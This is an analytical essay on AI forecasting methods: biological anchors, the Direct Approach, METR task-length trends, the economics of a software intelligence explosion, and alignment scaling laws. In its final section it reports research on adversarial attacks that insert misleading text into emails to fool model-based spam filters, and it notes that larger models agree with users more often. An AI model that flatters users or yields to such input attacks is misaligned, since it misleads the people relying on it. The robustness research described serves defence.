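Some well-known AI forecasts require training runs at or far beyond these limits. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated that training transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 methods would take between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP. TAI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The estimate uses an exponent based on early scaling research, which the Chinchilla result overturned two years later.

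### Biological anchors

Cotra's most heavily weighted scenarios assume that a transformative model would run on roughly as much computing power as the human brain. Her central figure, F, is 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, which is the time the model needs to process as much data as a person does in one second. From the ratio of computation to parameters in existing neural networks, she inferred a parameter count, P, of about 300 trillion. The training compute is then

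Train FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

K·P^α is the number of data points the model needs. H is the effective horizon, the subjective time it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately, but one learning skills whose results take a long time to appear might need years of experience per data point.

In a worked example, Cotra sets K to 1,700 and α to 0.8. The 0.8 came largely from Kaplan and colleagues, who had found that data must grow as about N^0.74 to keep a larger model from overfitting, or memorizing its training data. For the separate question of how to split a compute budget, their compute-optimal exponent of 0.73 implies that data should grow only as N^0.37. Cotra's 0.8 was therefore closer than their 0.37 to the later value of about 1.

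The table shows how setting α to 1 changes the compute requirement. The delays are based on Cotra's assumed trends for the years after 2025, as Epoch AI summarizes them. Algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, and spending doubles every two years. Together, these trends double the effective compute available about 1.3 times a year.

| Rule for data | Data points for 300 trillion parameters | Training compute with H = 1 second (FLOP) | Delay (years) |
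|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700·P^0.8 (Cotra) | 6.5 × 10^14 | 6.5 × 10^30 | – |
| 20·P (Chinchilla) | 6 × 10^15 | 6 × 10^31 | 2.5 |
| 1,700·P (only the exponent changed) | 5.1 × 10^17 | 5.1 × 10^33 | 7.4 |

The last row shows an easy mistake. K and α must be changed together, like the intercept and slope in Hammett's warning, because changing only one moves the line away from the data. The first two rules agree at about 4 billion parameters. Cotra's worked example, a model of 3 billion parameters that learns new video games, needs 65 billion data points under her rule and 60 billion under Chinchilla's. Her transformative model is 100,000 times larger, so the difference of 0.2 between the exponents raises Chinchilla's data requirement relative to hers by a factor of 100,000^0.2 = 10.

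Jacob Hilton did the same calculation in the comments on *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a post by nostalgebraist (2022) about the Chinchilla paper. He estimated a delay of a few years for anyone who relies on the brain-based scenarios. The delay to Cotra's overall forecast would be shorter, because those scenarios have only 65% of the weight. Another 10% goes to a scenario that uses the same rule but sets the parameter count to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million. For a model that small, Chinchilla's rule requires about 30% less data than Cotra's.

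Oddly, a better way to train models makes the forecast later. As nostalgebraist explained in the same discussion, this is because the forecast requires a model of a fixed size, however good smaller models become. If the target were a level of loss instead, better training would make the forecast earlier. If each data point is treated as a token, the refitted Chinchilla law implies that a model with a bit over 100 trillion parameters, trained on more data, would match the loss of Cotra's model with 20% to 25% less compute. The ninefold increase therefore comes mostly from basing the model's size on the brain's.

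Cotra had also treated the exponent of 0.8 as uncertain. nostalgebraist reread her report and found a broad prior with substantial weight on exponents of 1 and above, which made the Chinchilla result less important than it had first seemed. She was most uncertain about the horizon, for which she considered anything from one second to several years plausible. According to Epoch AI's summary, the short-horizon scenario centres on about 10^32 FLOP and the long-horizon one on about 10^37. At 1.3 doublings a year, that gap takes almost 13 years to close.

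Growth rates also mattered more than the exponent. Cotra's trends for prices and spending imply that training compute grows 1.9-fold a year after 2025, or about 500-fold in a decade. It would grow 1.7 million-fold in a decade at the annual rate of 4.2-fold that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph reported. Cotra's model gave a median of 2052. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a largely admiring retrospective, concludes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and puts most current views between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Correcting the exponent alone would have made Cotra's forecast later, moving it further from those views.

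### The Direct Approach

In 2023, Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, a forecast that replaces the comparison with the brain. It estimates how much compute a language model needs to write scientific papers that a reader can't distinguish from a scientist's. Epoch assumed that such a model would be as good at science as the people it imitates, and considered automated science the most likely way for software to be transformative. Epoch treats its estimate as an upper bound because AI might transform the world before it can imitate a scientist perfectly.

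The method turns loss into a number of tokens. Suppose a judge knows exactly how humans and the model write, and reads a text that could be by either. If the floor in the loss law is the true unpredictability of human text, each token gives the judge evidence that is on average equal to the model's reducible loss. Going from even odds to 90% certainty takes ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence, so the judge needs about

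k = 2.2 / (L − E)

tokens. Chinchilla has a reducible loss of 0.25, so an ideal judge could identify its writing after about nine tokens. Human judges are slower, and Epoch multiplies k by a slowdown factor that it puts between 6.6 and 433, with a midpoint of around 50. A human would then need about 450 tokens. For the judge to remain unsure through a paper of, say, 10,000 tokens, the reducible loss has to fall to about 0.011.

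The loss law gives the compute for that target. With the best split between model size and data, reducible loss falls as compute to the power −αβ/(α + β). These are the results for the three sets of constants from Chinchilla's data:

| Constants | Floor | Exponent of reducible loss | Compute needed in this example (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published by Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.154 | 3 × 10^32 |
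| Refitted, without the five outlying runs | 1.82 | 0.178 | 2 × 10^30 |
| Refitted, with those runs | 1.89 | 0.196 | 1 × 10^29 |

The first refit lowers the requirement more than a hundredfold. On a logarithmic scale, the steeper exponent and the higher floor each account for about half of that reduction. The higher floor lowers the requirement here because the target is a distance from the floor. In the invented example, it delayed the forecast because the target was a total error rate. But the standard error of the refitted floor is 0.03, almost three times the target distance, so the forecast requires a much more precise loss law than anyone has fitted.

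A test of the full model gives a similar result. In *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024), Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, put the refitted constants into Epoch's code. The median compute requirement fell from about 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP, the median date moved from 2054 to 2044, and the chance of TAI by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%. Putting the five outlying runs back made the forecast much earlier still. If compute grew 4.2-fold a year, a hundredfold drop in the requirement would bring the date forward by only about three years. Here it moves by ten, presumably because the model limits spending and algorithmic progress, so compute grows slowly by mid-century.

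The starting date of 2054 is later than the Direct Approach's usual result. Epoch's interactive version, which uses different inputs, gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. Convergence Analysis changed two inputs in that version but could not change the loss constants, so there is no basis for subtracting ten years from 2033. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, replaced the growth rates for spending and algorithmic progress with predictions from the institute's 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). Her median with the default inputs is slightly later than Epoch's because the model draws random samples and she averaged five runs.

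| Input changed | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Loss constants (code version) | 2054 | 2044 |
| Slowdown factor of 5–100 instead of 6.6–433 | 2033 | 2039 |
| Slowdown factor of 2–5 | 2033 | 2076 |
| Text must pass for ten times as long | 2033 | 2057 |
| Experts' growth rates | 2036 | 2052 |
| Superforecasters' growth rates | 2036 | 2065 |

The slowdown factor and the length of text have such large effects because the exponent is small. Making the text ten times longer requires a tenfold lower reducible loss, which takes about 3 million times the compute at an exponent of 0.154 and 400,000 times at 0.178. The top of Epoch's range for the slowdown factor is 66 times the bottom, which at the published exponent is a difference of nearly twelve orders of magnitude in compute. Epoch described an experiment that could measure this factor but did not run it, so the range was a judgment.

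The growth rates matter about as much. The superforecasters' inputs had spending rising by 6% to 11% a year, compared with Epoch's 34% to 91%, and Hadshar found that this difference was the largest single reason for the later date. Even with the superforecasters' growth rates, the model gives a 53% chance of TAI by 2070. When the superforecasters were asked directly for the chance of TAI, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, by 2070, their median answer was 3.75%. Most of their disagreement with the model must therefore come from something other than these inputs, and changing the exponent would not resolve it.

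The tests also understate how much a favourable change could matter, because the interactive version excludes any scenario in which training runs of up to 10^25 FLOP, the largest at the time, would already have produced TAI. With this exclusion, Convergence Analysis could not get a median earlier than 2025. Epoch AI presents the model's output as an illustration of what one might predict from well-informed extrapolation.

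### The length of tasks

Cotra's forecast and the Direct Approach both need a way to convert compute into ability. Other forecasts skip that step and extend a trend in ability over time. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, so they form a roughly straight line on a plot where only the vertical axis is logarithmic.

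The estimated growth rate of task length depends on which models the fit includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a doubling time for each of three starting years. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, which is 3.8 doublings short of 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work. The last column of the table shows the exponent that would link task length to training compute if compute grew 4.2-fold a year and accounted for all the progress.

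| Fit starts in | Doubling time (days) | Days from 12 to 167 hours | Reaches 167 hours | Equivalent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 | 747 | February 2028 | 0.90 |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 497 | June 2027 | 1.35 |
| 2024 | 88.6 | 337 | January 2027 | 1.99 |

These doubling times are growth rates, not scaling exponents, but they play the same role in a forecast. All three come from data, but choosing the starting year involves an assumption. A forecaster who starts in 2019 expects progress to return to its older, slower pace, while one who starts in 2024 expects the recent pace to last. METR's March 2026 correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, which probably lengthens the shortest doubling time by only a few days.

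Early evidence favours the faster rates. In METR's January table, GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a time horizon of 214 minutes. Doubling every 196.5 days from there, the horizon would have reached about seven hours by February 2026, well short of Opus 4.6's 12 hours. The growth between those two models corresponds to a doubling time of about 104 days, but two points are a weak basis for a forecast.

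### What happens if compute slows down

A trend over time can't show what would happen if its causes changed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measured how a model's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, depends on training compute. The paper used two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. For most of the models, it inferred the time horizon from scores on other benchmarks. Over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, the time horizon grew as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.454.

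At an exponent of 0.454, doubling the task length takes 4.6 times the compute, and going from 12 to 167 hours takes about 330 times. Compute growing 4.2-fold a year would need four years to supply that, far longer than any of METR's doubling times implies. Better algorithms would have to account for the rest, and Whitfill and colleagues calculate that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 2-fold to 37-fold. With the 88.6-day doubling time, the same calculation gives about 130-fold a year. More likely, 0.454 understates how much recent models gain from compute, since neither model family was trained to reason at length as newer models are.

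Whitfill and colleagues base their main forecast on the ratio of past growth in task length to past growth in compute, which was about 1 for OpenAI. They assume that progress in algorithms depends on the compute available for experiments, so slower compute growth also slows progress in algorithms. If compute growth halves, growth in task length halves too. They use the fitted slope, 0.454, as a check. Multiplying it by 1.95, to include the effect of compute on algorithms, gives 0.89, which supports a ratio of about 1.

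They then applied the ratio to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, AI systems can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. They reach 80% reliability seven years later than the trend suggests, because the 80% horizon is shorter today and more of its growth has to happen after compute growth slows. The model treats compute as the only input, which rules out a boom driven by AI systems doing the research themselves. Adding human researchers as an input barely changes the result, since halving compute growth then slows progress by 45% instead of 50%.

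The choice of curve matters more. The measured points level off slightly at the top, so Whitfill and colleagues also fitted a curve in which the exponent falls as compute grows. This curve fit only slightly better, accounting for 97.2% of the variation within families compared with 94.9% for the straight line, but it lengthened the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. Thirty data points from two families are not enough to choose between the curves with any confidence.

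The starting year of the trend can matter more than a slowdown in compute growth. If the 88.6-day doubling time had been right until now and compute growth halved today, task length would double every 177 days and reach 167 hours in 673 days. That is sooner than the 747 days the 2019 trend gives without a slowdown.

### An S-curve instead of an exponential

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data fit a plateau as well as they fit exponential growth. In February 2026 they fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

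That comparison favours the S-curve unfairly, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They minimized the error in minutes, so the few recent models with long horizons determine almost the whole fit, and a hundredfold error in GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds adds almost nothing to the total error. METR minimized the error in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every doubling the same weight. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and neither curve was tested on data that hadn't been used to fit it.

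The simple S-curve proved wrong within months. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after this curve's inflection point with a horizon of 214 minutes, so the ceiling can't be much above seven hours. But METR put Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and in May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Rovai's levelling-off curves failed in the same way when he fitted them too early.

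Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which multiplies two S-curves, one for a language model's basic ability and one for its trained reasoning. They prove that a series of S-curves, each rising as the previous one flattens, produces rapid growth that ends when no new technology arrives. In their fit, basic ability reaches its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning reaches its own in June 2026. The second model's projection stays close to METR's older trend until about 3 July 2026, then levels off.

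METR's measurements can't show whether that happened. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so 16 hours is only a lower bound for Mythos Preview. It also said its June figures were not robust, and it appears to have published no time horizons since. The measurements up to May were above the older trend, so the two-part model's forecasts were probably too low even before the date when they level off.

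The two-part model implies a limit that better tests could check. In this model, each of the two curves can at most double after June 2026, so task length can grow no more than fourfold from its level then. If that level was 16 hours, the ceiling is 64 hours, and a reliable measurement of 167 hours would rule out the model. METR would need a set of much longer tasks to make that measurement.

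## Does the case for a software intelligence explosion rest on measured exponents?

The forecasts so far mostly treat software progress as a trend that continues by itself or follows compute. AI systems that do AI research could change that. Better software makes these systems more capable or lets them run on less compute, so the same chips support a better or larger research workforce, which improves the software again. In a software intelligence explosion, this loop keeps accelerating progress without extra hardware.

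In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. AI agents in a research benchmark used about 500,000 tokens per run of up to eight hours. If AI systems matched expert researchers and took no more compute to run than today's systems, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. AI systems have not yet reached that level. By Anthropic's own count, they completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision.

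### When does progress accelerate?

Economists model research with an idea production function, which Whitfill and Wu write for AI as

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F^λ

Here A is software efficiency, F is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes the returns to adding researchers in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

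growth rate = θ·A^(φ − 1)·F^λ

If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find, so a team of fixed size improves the software more slowly over time. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, φ has been well below 1, so steady progress has required increasing research effort.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many of them, so F grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ + φ − 1). As long as φ is below 1, growth accelerates when

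r = λ/(1 − φ) > 1

If λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.68, for example, r is 1.25. Each time efficiency doubles, the extra researchers speed up progress by 32%, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas slows it by 20%. Together these raise the growth rate by about 6%. If φ is 0.5 instead, r is 0.8 and the growth rate falls by 7%. This is Ord's equation with p = λ + φ, so the threshold is again a value of the exponent, p = 1.

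The step from A to F depends on what A measures. If inference becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of a model. More efficient training instead produces a more capable model, and nobody knows how many extra researchers that added capability is worth. Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency.

### What past progress says about r

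A researcher can estimate r without knowing λ or φ. If software improves at a steady rate, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is therefore the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated r from historical data on several kinds of software, including computer vision and computer chess. *GATE* (2025), which presents Epoch AI's economic model, summarises their results as an r of about 1.25. Whitfill and Wu read the evidence more cautiously, saying that r could exceed 1 but that the evidence is imperfect and differs between fields.

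Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three subfields of AI research, measuring effort by the number of people who had published in each. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues give the 90% intervals as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one of the three excludes values below 1. These exponents were fitted, but they describe human researchers in a period when compute was growing fast, while the forecast depends on r for AI researchers with a fixed amount of compute.

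Data from steady growth also can't identify λ and φ separately. An r of 1.25 could come from λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.68, or from λ = 0.8 and φ = 0.36. Both pairs imply that progress accelerates, but at different rates. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates to get λ = 1.40 and 1 − φ = 1.01, which gives r = 1.39. With these values, each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. If the doubling time started at 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

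The same calculation with other values of λ gives very different results:

| λ | r | Time until progress is ten times faster | Software improvement by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 1.39 | 23 months | 3,900-fold |
| 0.40 | 1.39 | 4.5 years | Nearly a billionfold |
| 0.40 | 1.25 | 6.3 years | 3 trillionfold |

The first row needs a λ above 1, meaning that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Whitfill and Wu rule that out by assumption. The last two rows probably need more improvement than is possible. *GATE* caps further gains in software efficiency at 10,000-fold by default, though it calls this figure highly speculative. With λ = 0.4 and r = 1.25, the rate of progress would only have doubled by the time software reached that cap.

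### How GATE gets λ and φ

*GATE* simulates how AI automation affects the economy, so it needs λ and φ separately. It takes λ = 0.4 from Stockfish, a chess program for which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho had by far their best data. Dividing 0.4 by the estimated r of 1.25 gives 0.32, which *GATE* calls φ. In the notation used here, 0.32 is 1 − φ, so φ is 0.68. *GATE* therefore calculates φ from an r that covers several fields and a λ from chess.

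*GATE* then measures research effort in dollars instead of researchers. It multiplies 0.4 by 0.35, its assumption about how strongly labour input responds to spending, which lowers λ to 0.14 and leaves the 0.32 unchanged. Dividing 0.14 by 0.32 gives 0.44, which is the return to spending and could be mistaken for r, the return to researchers, which is still 1.25. The conversion may not suit AI systems that do research, because running more copies of a program does not push up salaries the way hiring more people tends to.

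The table of software parameters also contains a misprint. It gives the dollar-based λ a default of 0.0625 and a range of 0.14 to 1, which excludes the default. The default and the lower bound have probably been swapped, since the text gives λ as 0.14 and the hardware table has a default of 0.14 and a range that starts at 0.0625.

The printed value of θ, 0.0307, shows that *GATE* calculated it with λ = 0.14 rather than the 0.0625 in the table. *GATE* chooses θ so that software efficiency initially grows by 70% a year on research spending of $5 billion, and λ = 0.14 gives θ = 0.7/(5 × 10^9)^0.14 = 0.0307. Combining that θ with λ = 0.0625 would start the simulation with growth of only 12% a year.

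### What if research also needs compute?

So far, research effort has meant researchers alone, but AI researchers also need compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore make F a combination of labour and research compute, with an elasticity of substitution σ. They hold compute fixed and find a different condition for an explosion in each case:

- If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute, and the condition is λ + φ > 1, the same as r > 1.
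- If σ is exactly 1, the condition is sλ + φ > 1, where s is labour's share of research spending. This means that r must exceed 1/s.
- If σ is below 1, the condition is φ > 1.

The last condition is very hard to meet. Fixed compute then caps research effort, so progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next percentage gain easier. If that were true, a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

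These conditions describe the long run, and the ceiling may be a long way off. The next table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and compute doesn't. It assumes that labour initially accounts for 70% of research spending, the share used in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

| σ | Source of the value | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling on effort |
|---|---|---|---|
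| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments (rounded up from −0.10) | No increase | No increase |
| 0.45 | Whole economy, low estimate | 2.7-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 0.87 | Whole economy, high estimate | 55-fold | 3,200-fold |
| 0.89 | Whitfill and Wu, different compute prices | 65-fold | 23,000-fold |
| 1 | Cobb-Douglas | 126-fold | None |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, main estimate | 560-fold | None |

The whole-economy values come from a study that *GATE* cites. A forecaster who used them would conclude that an explosion is impossible, but at the upper end of those values research effort could still grow by a factor of thousands. The ceiling also depends heavily on labour's share of spending. If that share were only a third, the ceiling at σ = 0.89 would be about 30-fold instead of 23,000-fold.

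### Four laboratories, two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the staff and compute that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. The parameter σ measures how much a laboratory that minimizes its costs increases its compute per employee as compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. Across 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with 2.58% more research compute per employee (standard error 0.34).

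Another version of the model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Such experiments use more compute as the models grow, so the relevant quantity is research compute divided by training compute. This version gives a σ of −0.10 with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is consistent with zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

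The two versions disagree because compute became cheaper relative to wages while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Labour's share of spending fell in both. If laboratories spend a larger share on compute as it gets cheaper, they are probably using it in place of labour, but if they spend a larger share on experiments as those get more expensive, they probably can't do without them.

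Whitfill and Wu also varied the data and the method. These are the results, with standard errors in brackets:

| Variation | σ for compute | σ for frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
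| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but calculating compute prices differently lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. The lower estimate is only one standard error below 1, so it doesn't establish that compute is a bottleneck, but the change makes the main estimate look fragile.

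The weakest input is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu estimated from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year. If the true ratio was different but constant, σ would not change, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong.

The second estimate is affected most, because a constant ratio means that the number of frontier experiments never changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression. The estimate of σ then depends only on whether companies facing higher relative wages had fewer staff for a given amount of training compute, which is weak evidence about experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments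 and 10% to final training runs.

Whitfill and Wu fitted σ, but their estimate depends on an assumed ratio and on what counts as an input to research. They left estimating λ and φ for future work.

### The dispute over compute

Eth and Davidson (2025), in a report for the research organisation Forethought, argue that r probably exceeds 1. They also think compute is a weaker bottleneck than analogies with the rest of the economy suggest. Both also co-wrote Chan's paper, which lists several ways around the bottleneck. Researchers could learn more from small experiments, use better software to run experiments with less compute, or look for improvements that need no experiments.

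Chan and colleagues cite the scaling laws of Kaplan and of Hoffmann as evidence that extrapolation from very small experiments already works. I think the example is evidence both for and against this. Small runs revealed the general pattern, but Kaplan's exponent was wrong, largely because of errors that mattered most in small models.

Reducing the compute needed for experiments may not help if the useful ones have to be close to the size of the largest models. Better software makes research and frontier training more efficient in the same proportion, so a laboratory can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before.

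Critics also argue that allowing for compute brings r below 1. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r attribute all past progress to researchers, including the part that came from growth in their compute. If σ is 1 and compute grew as fast as the number of researchers, the r for labour alone is the published r multiplied by labour's share. With a share of 70%, the average estimate of 1.39 falls to 0.97, and the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.84 to 1.33. According to another Epoch AI estimate, researchers' salaries made up only about a third of the cost of developing models. With that share, even the highest central estimate falls to 0.63. If compute grew faster than the number of researchers, the correction is larger.

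Rapid growth in compute can inflate r in another way, because some software improvements, such as the transformer, work much better at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate that algorithms for training language models improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the problem with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. If compute stopped growing when it just matched the algorithms, a thousandfold better algorithm would add nothing. An r estimated while compute was growing would not reflect this limit at all.

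The same paper suggests that the problem may be less serious than it looks. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected more compute every year, and with a fixed amount they might have looked for different ones. Chan and colleagues add that estimates of r could be too low, because most leave out improvements made after the main training run and because a more capable system may be worth more than any number of extra copies of a weaker one.

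### How strong is the loop now?

The condition r > 1 applies once AI systems do all the research. Until then, a 1% improvement in software increases research effort by less than 1%, so r has to be higher for progress to accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the condition for this case as

r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of software on capability) > 1

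The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The last factor was fitted by regressing ECI on training compute, which gave 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase in compute. Using this value for software assumes that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more compute, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't quite true.

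The value of r was set to exactly 1 because algorithms were found to have improved about threefold a year and research effort was taken to have grown threefold as well. The figure for algorithms comes from an earlier study. The figure for research effort is an average of growth in staff at AI companies, which was two- to threefold a year, and growth in the stock of chips, which was 3.3-fold. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research budgets between staff and chips, so that average is partly an assumption.

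With those two values, progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. No study has measured this effect directly, so the paper offers a rough calculation. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, the ECI score rose by 16 points. When the older model came out in February 2025, AI gave engineers little or no measurable speed-up. Anthropic staff surveyed for the system card of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, later reported a fourfold speed-up. Going from no speed-up to a fourfold one over 16 points requires a 9% increase per point. This is below the 15% threshold, and the paper describes the fourfold figure as very likely too high, so it concludes that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

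That conclusion depends on r being close to 1. A fourfold speed-up over 16 points means a 1% improvement in software raises research effort by about 0.56%, so the break-even value of r is 1/0.56, or about 1.8. Two estimates are higher than that. The highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates is 1.9, and a 2026 estimate of tenfold annual progress in algorithms implies an r of 2.1 if research effort still grew only threefold. Research effort has probably grown faster lately, which would lower the second figure, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months. If the speed-up is only twofold, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the break-even r is about 3.6.

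The 9% is also an average over a period when AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold speed-up had come with the last nine points, the effect over those points would have been at the threshold. In a METR note, two of the paper's authors call the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop and describe their calibration as a loose first draft.

Chan and colleagues assume away this uncertainty when they model full automation. They assume that research effort grows in exact proportion to software efficiency, which replaces the 0.56 with 1, and they use Ho and Whitfill's values for r and λ. They did not estimate any of these exponents themselves. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report the data needed for better estimates.

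The AI systems may also be unable to do some parts of the research. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if it reduced that process's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double. An acceleration that looked self-sustaining would then prove temporary.

In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive the condition under which several feedback loops together cause acceleration. Better AI can raise output or revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. Loops that are too weak to cause acceleration on their own can still do so in combination. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a version of the condition in which the strengths of the loops are added and must total at least 1. If the software loop contributes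 0.56, the economic loops have to supply at least 0.44.

Including them requires five more elasticities. One of the most important is the effect of AI capability on economic output, and there is little direct evidence for it. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

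## Does the effort of making models safe grow faster than the models?

Faster software progress would also give developers more capable models to make safe. Whether that work grows faster or slower than the models depends on another exponent, and the published findings are mixed. For instance, larger models agree with their users more often but need fewer examples to learn to resist attacks. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proposes measuring a separate exponent for each risk and makes a first attempt.

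### The budget has an exponent too

Canale starts with a safety target, such as at most 10% false answers on a test, and a fixed training method for reaching it. For a model with N parameters, the effort needed is a·N^α. Effort can mean training examples, compute, the number of failures to fix, or the capability lost along the way. Larger models usually come with larger budgets, so Canale compares the effort with a budget that grows as N^β. The share of the budget that safety takes up is then proportional to

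N^α / N^β = N^(α − β)

The share falls as models grow if α is below β, and rises until the budget runs out if α is above β. The break-even value of α is β, which equals 1 only if the budget is proportional to N.

Suppose a developer sets aside a fixed percentage of training compute for safety. If models of every size train on the same number of tokens, compute is proportional to N and β is 1. In compute-optimal training, β is 1/a, where a is the compute-optimal exponent. Compute then grows roughly as N², so β is about 2, though Kaplan's value of 0.73 for a would give 1.4. If the safety team's budget never changes, β is 0. With α = 0.6, making the model ten times larger multiplies safety's share of the budget by 4 if β is 0, by 0.4 if β is 1, and by 0.04 if β is 2.

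The exponent also depends on whether effort is measured in examples or in compute. Training on one example takes compute proportional to N, so the exponent for examples is one lower than the exponent for compute, and a threshold of 1 for compute corresponds to a threshold of 0 for examples.

### What the measurements found

Canale's first measurement uses data from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024). Howe and colleagues turned Pythia, a family of open models, into spam filters and trained them to resist attacks that add misleading text to an email. In each round of this adversarial training, they attacked 200 emails and then trained the model on a mix of attacked and ordinary ones.

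Canale registered the analysis before looking at the outcomes. Across eight model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the compute needed to cut the attack's success rate to 10% without hurting normal accuracy grew as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. Pythia's developers used 300 billion tokens at every size, so pretraining compute grew roughly in proportion to N, and a budget set as a fixed share of it has a β of 1. From the smallest model to the largest, defence compute rose about 33-fold and pretraining compute about 340-fold, so defence fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute to 0.03%.

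Setting the target at 5% gave an exponent of 0.58, setting it at 20% gave 0.47, and leaving out one size at a time gave 0.55 to 0.66. A bigger worry is that the training recipe changed with size. The smallest model went through up to 60 rounds and the largest through five, and the attacks got stronger more slowly for the small models. That probably made small models seem to take more effort to defend than they do, which would make the exponent too low. The four smallest sizes shared one recipe, but on their own they give an exponent of 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the full estimate is too low. When the training used a weaker attack, no model reached the target, so there was no exponent to estimate.

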